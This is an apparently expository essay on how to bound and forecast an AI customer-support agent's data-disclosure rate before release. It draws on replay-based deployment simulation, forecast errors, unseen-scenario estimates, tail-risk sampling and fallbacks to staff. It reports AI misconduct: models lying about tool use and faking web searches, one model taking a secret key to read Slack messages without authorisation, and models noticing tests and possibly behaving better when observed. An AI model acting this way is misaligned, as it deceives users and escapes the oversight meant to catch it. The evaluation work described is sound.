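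Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right about 9 of the 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts about 7. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 8 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. Deployment simulation therefore did better on large changes, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

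The method also forecasts the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three releases, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. Here are six of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

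| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's realised rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. But for fabricated facts, the simulation was much less accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

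Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this simple assumption, but the results do not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. Calculator hacking contributed a lot to the poor average, but the simple assumption would still have done slightly better if that category were excluded.

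The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours the simple assumption that rates stay the same. Their forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't use this to decide which forecast to trust, because it learns which rates have changed only after the release.

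The direction of the errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts matters more for safety. In nine of the 20 categories, the realised rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast, while no forecast was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5. All the large errors therefore made the model look safer than it was.

### Where the errors came from

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 made them 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

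To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The model and the kind of conversation were then the same as in the live service, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own, which isolates the effect of the changed conversations. The two errors multiply:

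realised rate / forecast = (realised rate / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)) × (*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)).

Errors in opposite directions can partly hide each other. For example, if the environment halves the rate of a misbehaviour and the old conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is 25% too low.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this, which should reduce future errors, but measuring the reduction will require forecasts for later releases.

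The support company can do part of this check before release by replaying the old agent on its own log, where the realised rate is already known. If the old agent disclosed data in 8 of every 100,000 live sessions but only 4 of every 100,000 replayed ones, the replay environment reproduces only half the disclosures. Doubling the new agent's forecast would be a reasonable first correction, although the environment may distort the new agent's behaviour differently. For example, a name search that the old agent never used could fail in the replay, and this check would not detect it.

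The age of the log also matters. Williams and colleagues report that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between releases. They sampled conversations from a long period and now think recent ones might have worked better. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users.

### What changed after the forecasts were registered

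The researchers filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind to them.

After looking, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured their own method. One was in the calculation of the estimates from Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. Correcting them changed the results as follows:

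| Version | Wins against previous model's rates | p-value | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team's forecasts, filed before the release, did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% level. The last p-value is just below 5%, but the researchers say not to treat this result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, which show how much a result can depend on late changes. The support company should likewise record its forecasts and its grader's instructions before release, and keep the original version of anything it changes.

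### Simulating tools

An agent that uses tools is harder to replay, because the tools depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could do the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model produce the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for programming, choosing only sessions for which they could recover the state of the code. The simulating model had four aids:

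- the original session, so that it could repeat earlier results and errors
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, received a real and a simulated ending to the same beginning and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

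This shows that one judge could not tell the endings apart, but a forecast also needs the simulation to produce the right amount of misbehaviour. To test this, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. The simulated rates were similar to the real ones, and sampling error could explain most of the differences. This is better evidence, but it comes from the same model that wrote the original sessions, and those sessions are less useful when a new model takes a different path.

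The support company's name search is an example of such a path. If a language model invents the search results, the number of disclosures depends on how often it invents two customers with the same name. The company should instead run the search on a copy of the database from the day of the session. It can also let the agent change addresses in that copy without affecting real customers.

### A later test with GPT-6 Astra

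OpenAI used deployment simulation again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's.

That is 53% fewer, but the counts are so small that sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without authorisation. The support company wants its replay to find this kind of failure, where an ordinary debugging request leads to unauthorised access.

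The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of cases. OpenAI presents the results as evidence about use inside the company and warns that outside users bring different tasks.

### Whether the model notices the replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast of misbehaviour too low. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because they begin with real users. To check, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, and searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about tests or oversight.

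| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasons about how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay was far closer to real use than most conventional tests. On all three measures, its rates were slightly lower than the real ones but within a factor of 2.6. A comment on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test, may be more common in the live service.

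The results for Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several older models produced the original sessions, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. OpenAI therefore considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Excluding those tasks helps only if a model that suspects a test mentions it in its reasoning.

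### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't usually obtain a developer's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could replace them. It used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who had access to OpenAI's own data, compared the results with real use in 19 categories.

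They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the realised rate. That is close enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to check whether a failure rate is within a tolerance. Williams and colleagues compared two sources of conversations directly on three models, and the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

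Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, although the model that produced the original conversations did not do this. Old conversations can therefore bring out faults specific to a new model. The researchers also hid the models' reasoning from the grader, since outsiders rarely see it. The average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behavior, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

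The predictions were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This can't be a ratio of typical multiplicative errors, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. It may refer to absolute errors, which would be larger anyway because several of these behaviours are common. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

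The same method can compare models from different developers. GPT-5.4 judged the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, the researchers compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-risk situations. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat test may measure a general tendency that also shows up in high-risk situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour models from OpenAI, its developer. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

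For the support company, public conversations would be a poor substitute for its own log. They contain no order lookups, refund forms or customer records, so the new agent would have little to disclose.

### Adding the forecast error to the bound

Suppose the company replays its 100,000 sessions with the new agent and counts ten disclosures. The binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.017% on the disclosure rate at 95% confidence. The bound accounts for the limited number of sessions, but it assumes the new agent will behave in the live service as it did in the replay.

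The GPT-5.4 forecasts show how misleading a binomial confidence interval can be. For fabricated facts, a forecast of 127.2 per 100,000 from about 200,000 replies has a 95% interval of roughly 112 to 143, but the realised rate was 322.3. For calculator hacking, the interval would extend up to about 5, but the realised rate was 35.2. Replaying more conversations would have narrowed both intervals without moving them closer to the realised rates.

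The company should therefore treat a replayed rate as a forecast and raise its bound to allow for the errors seen in earlier forecasts. In 19 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the actual rate was at most about 3.5 times the forecast. If the company's replay were equally reliable, multiplying the bound by 3.5 would give 0.06%, or 6,000 disclosures a year. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would raise the bound to about 0.36%, or 36,000 a year.

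These factors describe OpenAI's software and users, so another company needs to measure its own. It can replay each past version's logs with the next version and compare the forecasts with what happened. If it has 19 past forecast errors and the next error comes from the same process, the next has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. But testing 19 rules in one release doesn't give 19 independent errors, because one fault in the replay environment can affect them all. A company with only two or three past releases has little basis for choosing a factor and would learn more from a small pilot with real customers.

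If the replay contains no disclosures, the company should multiply the upper bound on the disclosure rate, not the observed rate of zero. With a factor of 3.5, meeting its limit of 1.4 in a million would require showing that the replayed rate is below 0.4 in a million. That would take about 7.5 million sessions without a disclosure, 75 times as many as its log contains.

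## Correcting for scenarios the log does not contain

Even a perfect replay omits sessions that nobody logged. To isolate this problem, suppose the new agent has already served 100,000 real sessions without a disclosure. If the sessions are independent, its violation rate is at most 0.003% at 95% confidence. Next year's 10 million sessions will include kinds missing from those 100,000. Whether they weaken the bound depends on why they were missing.

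### When missing kinds matter

If next year's sessions come from the same population and the agent stays the same, the bound already covers kinds of session that nobody has seen, because it limits *V*(*x*), an average over the whole population. A company that added an allowance for unseen kinds would be counting the same risk twice.

Missing kinds of session matter when the population changes, for instance when the company opens the agent to joint accounts. They also matter when the agent changes, because a new tool can make a harmless kind of session dangerous.

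Finally, unseen kinds of session matter if the company wants a guarantee for each kind and not just for the average. Suppose unseen kinds make up 1.2% of traffic. If every violation falls among them, their violation rate could be as high as 0.003%/1.2%, or 0.25%, without breaking the overall bound of 0.003%. If those kinds are all equally common, one in 400 of them could then violate the constraint in every session.

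### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The company can estimate that 1.2% from the log. It sorts the sessions into kinds, for example by topic, account type and tools used, and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. If 100,000 sessions include 1,200 such kinds, the company estimates that 1,200/100,000, or 1.2%, of future sessions will belong to kinds the log does not contain.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and Good later forgot Turing's simple justification for it.

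A short calculation shows why it works. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a session is of kind *k*. This kind is missing from *n* sessions with probability (1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*. The expected share of traffic in missing kinds, called the missing mass, is therefore

Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*, summed over all kinds.

In a log of *n* + 1 sessions, kind *k* appears exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*. Adding these probabilities over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by *n* + 1 gives the expected missing mass after *n* sessions. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, points out that a log of *n* sessions therefore strictly estimates the missing mass after *n* − 1. With 100,000 sessions the difference is negligible.

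The estimate has a sampling error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews guarantees by McAllester and Ortiz that hold however common or rare the kinds are. For this log, they imply with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 2.8%.

Repeated sessions from the same customer make the estimate too low. If a customer opens five sessions about the same unusual problem, that kind of session appears five times in the log and isn't counted among those seen only once. The company can avoid this by keeping one random session per customer, but if each customer had 20 sessions, the log shrinks to 5,000. *Forking* applied the estimator to text and found that it closely followed the pattern of new continuations but underestimated how common they were.

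Software testers use the same estimator when they run a program on large numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) shows that the estimator gives an upper bound on the probability of an undiscovered error when no test has exposed one. For the support company that bound is 1.2%, which doesn't help because it is 400 times the 0.003% bound the company already has.

### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how finely the company divides its sessions. The same log might give these results:

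| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| First tool the agent calls | 0 | 0% |
| Topic, account type and tools used | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| The same, plus language and order of tool calls | 9,000 | 9% |
| Exact wording of the customer's messages | 99,500 | 99.5% |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports that the share of data in states with too few examples rose as the same recordings were sorted into finer states. The user chooses how many examples are enough. The public dataset contained 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting these by activity gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78.

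In another dataset, divided even more finely, about 95% of the recordings were in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that such gaps are a general property of deployed systems. A simpler explanation is that 275 admissions are too few to put five cases in many of the codes. Despite the paper's title, these figures are not Good–Turing estimates, because the calculation uses each state's share of the sample as its probability and so assigns zero to any state that never appeared.

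A useful definition separates sessions that the agent might handle differently and merges the rest. When in doubt, the company should separate them, since this makes the estimate too high rather than too low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise keeps paraphrases separate and describes its estimates as upper bounds on novelty.

The estimator covers only the kinds of scenario that the logged population could have produced. Joint accounts had no chance of appearing, so no definition will make the estimator detect them.

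### Coverage of a declared domain

To find such gaps, the company has to list the conditions it expects the agent to face and compare the list with the log. Engineers call this declared range of conditions an operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers of AI for aircraft to show that their tests cover the whole domain, but it has not specified how.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five quantities describe an encounter, including the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest. Dividing each into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations.

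The researchers then merged all values of the previous advice and all values of the other aircraft's vertical speed, which left 192,000 combinations. Next they removed those that could not plausibly end in a near collision. For example, an aircraft climbing or descending at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can't get within 100 feet of another's altitude in 10 seconds if they start more than about 630 feet apart. This left 76,416 combinations.

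The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because they can turn it into new simulations. For the support company, that list would include every combination involving joint accounts.

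The percentage also depends on merging the previous-advice values. VerticalCAS uses its previous advice to keep its advice consistent, so merging those values hides differences in its behaviour. If all 55 million combinations were kept, 1.97 million rows could cover at most 3.6% of them.

### Why full coverage can hide many failures

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single data point falls in it, whether or not the system behaved correctly. They call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

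In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a self-driving car that has to swerve around a truck blocking a T-junction. They report that their 1,880 simulations covered 100% of their parameter space, but the steering manoeuvres avoided a collision in only 81% of cases.

One test also reveals little about the rest of its cell. Measuring the success rate in a single cell to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, according to a formula in the same paper. The whole study ran only about a tenth as many.

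Cells also receive different amounts of traffic. If the support company has covered 990 of 1,000 cells, the ten empty ones could contain 0.01% of next year's sessions or 20%. A log that covers only 2.62% of cells could still represent nearly all the traffic.

For text and video, someone also has to assign each scenario to a cell. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) sort driving scenes using a published list of 95 types of conflict between road users. People label a few scenes, a large model trained on these labels more, and a small model learns to reproduce the large model's labels. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the labels. Even a few errors can make an empty cell look covered. If a labeller wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 sessions as involving a joint account, a log of 100,000 sessions with no joint accounts will appear to contain about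 ten.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest sessions

Even when the population has not changed, the log can miss some failures simply because they are rare. A log with no failures gives an upper bound on how common they are, but the company may also want to forecast how bad the riskiest session in a year will be.

Jones and colleagues make such forecasts from the failure probability of each test query, *p*. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts that for many distributions the highest score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

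Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the company's sessions have a failure probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the trend continues in a straight line, each further tenfold increase in sessions divides −ln *p* by 1.5 again.

| Sessions | Failure probability of the riskiest session |
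|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

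The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one leans towards caution, but a developer who relied on it would still often underestimate the risk. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether some query would fail more than half the time.

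The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same population, so it can't forecast anything about joint accounts. It also assumes that the riskiest sessions in the test follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones over a year. If a database fault makes the agent fail every time in 1 session in a million, a test of 1,000 sessions will probably miss it, and the line will describe a milder problem.

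### Making failures more common, then correcting

Measuring a small *p* by repetition takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce it with importance sampling, the same method that can reweight a log. Unlike someone working from a log, they can choose what to sample from, and they use a version of the model that fails often.

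To create the altered model, researchers compare the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activity while it writes. The altered model may write only the first few tokens of an answer, with the original writing the rest, which keeps the two similar. The weights work as they do for a log. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

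The researchers tested five small open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Directly sampling 500 answers would miss a failure that rare 95% of the time.

Such failures affect many requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

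Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimated risk. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The lower figure is hard to verify because the direct sampling used for comparison stopped at 10,000 answers. Still, a company that merges paraphrases into one kind may hide large differences in risk.

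Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewrites to accurately predict the worst failure probability in the other 70%. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had a rewrite in the first. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, not for new kinds of request.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model usually lacks. It also relies on an automatic judge, and the tests covered only single replies. If the alteration doesn't make a certain type of leak more likely, few of those leaks will appear in the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low.

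In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate a failure's probability in stages, without needing the model's weights. They generate random prompts, keep the ones with the worst responses, create similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the prompts after three stages cause a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models write excessively long answers. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

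### Adding the part outside the evidence

For joint accounts, the company needs a bound that states separately what it knows and what it doesn't. Let *u* be the share of next year's sessions that lie outside the evidence. Let *V*_in be the violation rate in the sessions that the evidence covers, and *V*_out the rate in the others. Every session belongs to one group or the other, so

*V* = (1 − *u*)*V*_in + *uV*_out.

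If ε_in and ε_out are upper bounds on the two rates, then

*V* ≤ (1 − *u*)ε_in + *u*ε_out.

Pal and colleagues split a classifier's accuracy in the same way. The company should include only sessions that the logged population could not have produced, such as those with joint accounts. Including the 1.2% from the Good–Turing estimate as well would count it twice. If ε_in comes from a replay, it also has to include an allowance for replay error.

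Suppose joint accounts will make up 0.5% of sessions, and ε_in is 0.003%. If the company knows nothing about them, ε_out is 100% and the bound is

0.995 × 0.003% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 0.503%,

or about 50,300 disclosures a year. Almost all of this comes from the joint accounts.

Even a little evidence about joint accounts lowers the bound sharply. Suppose the company runs a pilot with 3,000 joint-account sessions in which staff check every reply before it goes out, and they find no disclosures. Splitting the 5% chance of error between the two groups makes ε_in 0.0037% and ε_out 0.12%. The combined bound is then 0.0043%, or about 430 disclosures a year. This bound holds only if the pilot customers resemble the later ones.

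The value of *u* is also a forecast. If joint accounts are twice as popular as forecast, the part of the bound that comes from them doubles. The company can turn the forecast into a limit by admitting only a fixed number of joint accounts. The forecast describes ordinary customers, but an opponent can choose sessions outside the evidence.

### Handing unfamiliar sessions to a person

Instead of gathering evidence, the company can use a fallback that passes unfamiliar sessions to a person. If the fallback catches a share *c* of them and has a violation rate of *f* itself, the bound becomes

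*V* ≤ (1 − *u*)ε_in + *u*[(1 − *c*)ε_out + *cf*].

With ε_out still at 100%, the results are:

| Unfamiliar sessions caught | Violation rate of the fallback | Upper bound | Disclosures allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.503% | 50,300 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.008% | 800 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.053% | 5,300 |
| 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.008% | 810 |
| 99% | 1 in 50 | 0.018% | 1,790 |

A fallback that catches 99% of unfamiliar sessions and never violates the constraint reduces the bound about 63-fold. The company has to justify both assumptions.

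A catch rate near 100% is plausible for joint accounts, because the database records the account type and ordinary code can check it before the agent replies. That rate is much harder to justify for kinds of scenarios nobody has thought of, because the detector has to recognise that a session is unusual, and the most dangerous sessions may look ordinary. For example, if a couple shares one login, both the detector and the agent will treat the account as normal, so the company shouldn't assume that the agent does well in the sessions the detector misses.

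The company can test the detector by withholding a known kind of session, such as returns from abroad, from the data used to build it, then checking whether the detector flags those sessions. To show a catch rate of 99% at 95% confidence, the detector would have to flag all of 299 such sessions. As with the planted kinds of misbehaviour, showing this rate for kinds in general would require testing 299 different kinds, all of which somebody would already have thought of.

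A session may begin as a routine parcel query and become unfamiliar only at the fourth message. The detector therefore has to check every draft reply before the customer sees it, because a flag raised after a disclosure is too late to prevent it.

The assumption that the fallback never violates the constraint is also doubtful. At the earlier rate of one staff disclosure in 5,000 handovers, the sessions the detector catches add only about ten disclosures a year. But if the detector also flags 2% of ordinary sessions, these false alarms give staff about 199,000 extra handovers, which lead to about 40 more disclosures.

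However, the rate of 1 in 5,000 comes from ordinary handovers. Staff who have never handled a joint account may not know that the two holders can't see each other's payment details. If they get this wrong in 1 in 50 sessions, the fallback accounts for more than half of the bound. The company should train staff on the new rule and measure their error rate on joint accounts before it relies on the handover.

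## Stating the guarantee and keeping it valid

The support company now has a separate correction for each weakness in its evidence. To decide whether to release the new agent, it has to apply them all to the same number.

### Combining the corrections

Suppose the company replays 100,000 logged sessions, 20 from each of 5,000 customers, through the new agent, and the grader finds no disclosures. Joint accounts will make up 0.5% of next year's sessions, and a detector routes 99% of those to staff.

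| Step | Upper bound | Disclosing sessions in 10 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the 100,000 sessions as independent | 0.003% | 300 | Statistics |
| Count 5,000 customers instead | 0.06% | 6,000 | Statistics |
| Divide by the grader's recall of 80% | 0.075% | 7,500 | Measurement |
| Multiply by three for replay error | 0.225% | 22,500 | Judgement |
| Add the joint-account sessions that the detector misses | 0.23% | 22,900 | Forecast and detector test |

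The last step assumes that the agent discloses data in every session the detector misses:

0.995 × 0.225% + 0.005 × 0.01 × 100% ≈ 0.229%.

The 95% confidence level applies to the 0.06% figure and covers only the risk that the customers in the log are unrepresentative by chance. Also accounting for error in the recall estimate would raise the third row to 0.11% and the total to about 0.33%.

The factor of three has no confidence level. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4, three were more than three times as common as predicted. Extremist content and replies that encourage emotional dependence were only slightly above three times, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. With a factor of 21, the company's total would be 1.6%. The company should therefore publish the 0.075% and the factor separately, so that a reader who distrusts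 the factor can substitute another.

### When the bound is above the tolerance

Suppose the tolerance was 0.01%. The bound is 23 times as high, so the company can't show that the agent is safe enough, although the agent may be very safe. The company has three options.

The company can collect more data. The missed joint accounts use up 0.005%, which leaves about 0.005% for everything else. After the allowances for replay and recall, the company would need about 224,000 customers without a disclosure, nearly half of its 500,000, though one random session from each would be enough. If joint accounts prove twice as popular as forecast, the missed ones alone will use up the whole tolerance, however many sessions the company replays.

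The company could narrow the use by releasing the agent to 80,000 randomly chosen customers for three months, or about 400,000 sessions. Even at a rate of 0.23%, about 920 sessions would disclose data, fewer than the 1,000 a year that the tolerance allows at full volume. The rate might still exceed the tolerance during those months, and the company would have to accept that openly. Handing more sessions to staff wouldn't work, because staff disclose data in 1 of 5,000 handovers, or 0.02%, which is twice the tolerance.

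In return, it would get live sessions, which need no allowance for replay error. If the grader found no disclosures among the 80,000 customers, the combined bound would fall to just under 0.01%. Only a very good agent would pass, because even with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the grader would find about three disclosures on average.

The company can instead remove the capability by having the database return only the logged-in customer's records. A leak from the database would then require the permissions to fail, and 30,000 independent automated tests without a failure would support an upper limit of 0.01% for that route. The company should try this first, because it takes little work and doesn't depend on the factor of three. It would still rely on the filter to prevent leaks by other routes.

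### A bad statement and a good one

A company in a hurry might write: "We tested our agent on 100,000 real conversations, and it protects customer data 99.997% of the time."

A complete statement for the three-month release has more parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The agent shows no customer another customer's data |
| System | Version 2.0, with the model, instructions, tools and filter settings recorded on 1 October 2026 |
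| Population and dates | Sessions of 80,000 randomly chosen customers from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, excluding deliberate attacks |
| Strictness | Most sessions, not every session |
| Tolerance | 1,000 disclosing sessions a year, or 0.01% of 10 million |
| Bound | 0.23% of sessions during the release |
| Confidence | 95%, for sampling error only |
| Grader | A language model with fixed instructions that finds 80% of disclosures; staff confirm every flag |
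| Assumptions | Customers are independent; live rates are at most three times replayed ones (a judgement); joint accounts are at most 0.5% of sessions |
| Fallback | Staff handle every session that the detector flags, including 99% of joint-account sessions |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or any earlier change to the model, instructions, tools or customer groups |
| Breach | Staff take over all sessions the same day, and the company informs the people affected |

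The figure in the bad statement comes from the first row of the calculation, before any correction. "Real conversations" is misleading because the customers were talking to the old agent. A reader can't tell whether 99.997% describes sessions or confidence, or when the claim stops applying.

The bad statement is also hard to prove wrong. If staff confirmed 40 disclosures during the three months, the company could reply that it had only described a test. Under the complete statement, 40 detected disclosures at 80% recall imply about 50 in total, or 0.0125% of sessions. That is within the bound but above the tolerance, so the company can't extend the release to everyone.

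### Comparing the forecast with live sessions

After release, the support company should run the same grader on live sessions, as Williams and colleagues did from the 7th to the 21st day after GPT-5.4's release. This would give the company its first measurement of its own replay error, which is better evidence for its next release than OpenAI's errors are.

One bad week may mean little, because OpenAI's rates varied considerably from week to week. But the largest changes in its data came between models, so a big jump after a release deserves attention.

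### An alarm with a known false-alarm rate

A check after three weeks is too late if the agent is leaking data every hour. The company can reverse the e-process for testing a new agent, so that the score rises with violations instead of clean sessions.

The tolerance is 0.01%, and the grader finds 80% of disclosures, so the detected rate should be at most ε = 0.008%. The company picks a rate that would clearly be too high, say *q* = 0.04%. The score starts at 1 every Monday. Each confirmed disclosure multiplies it by *q*/ε = 5, and each other session multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − ε), or about 0.9997. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 260.

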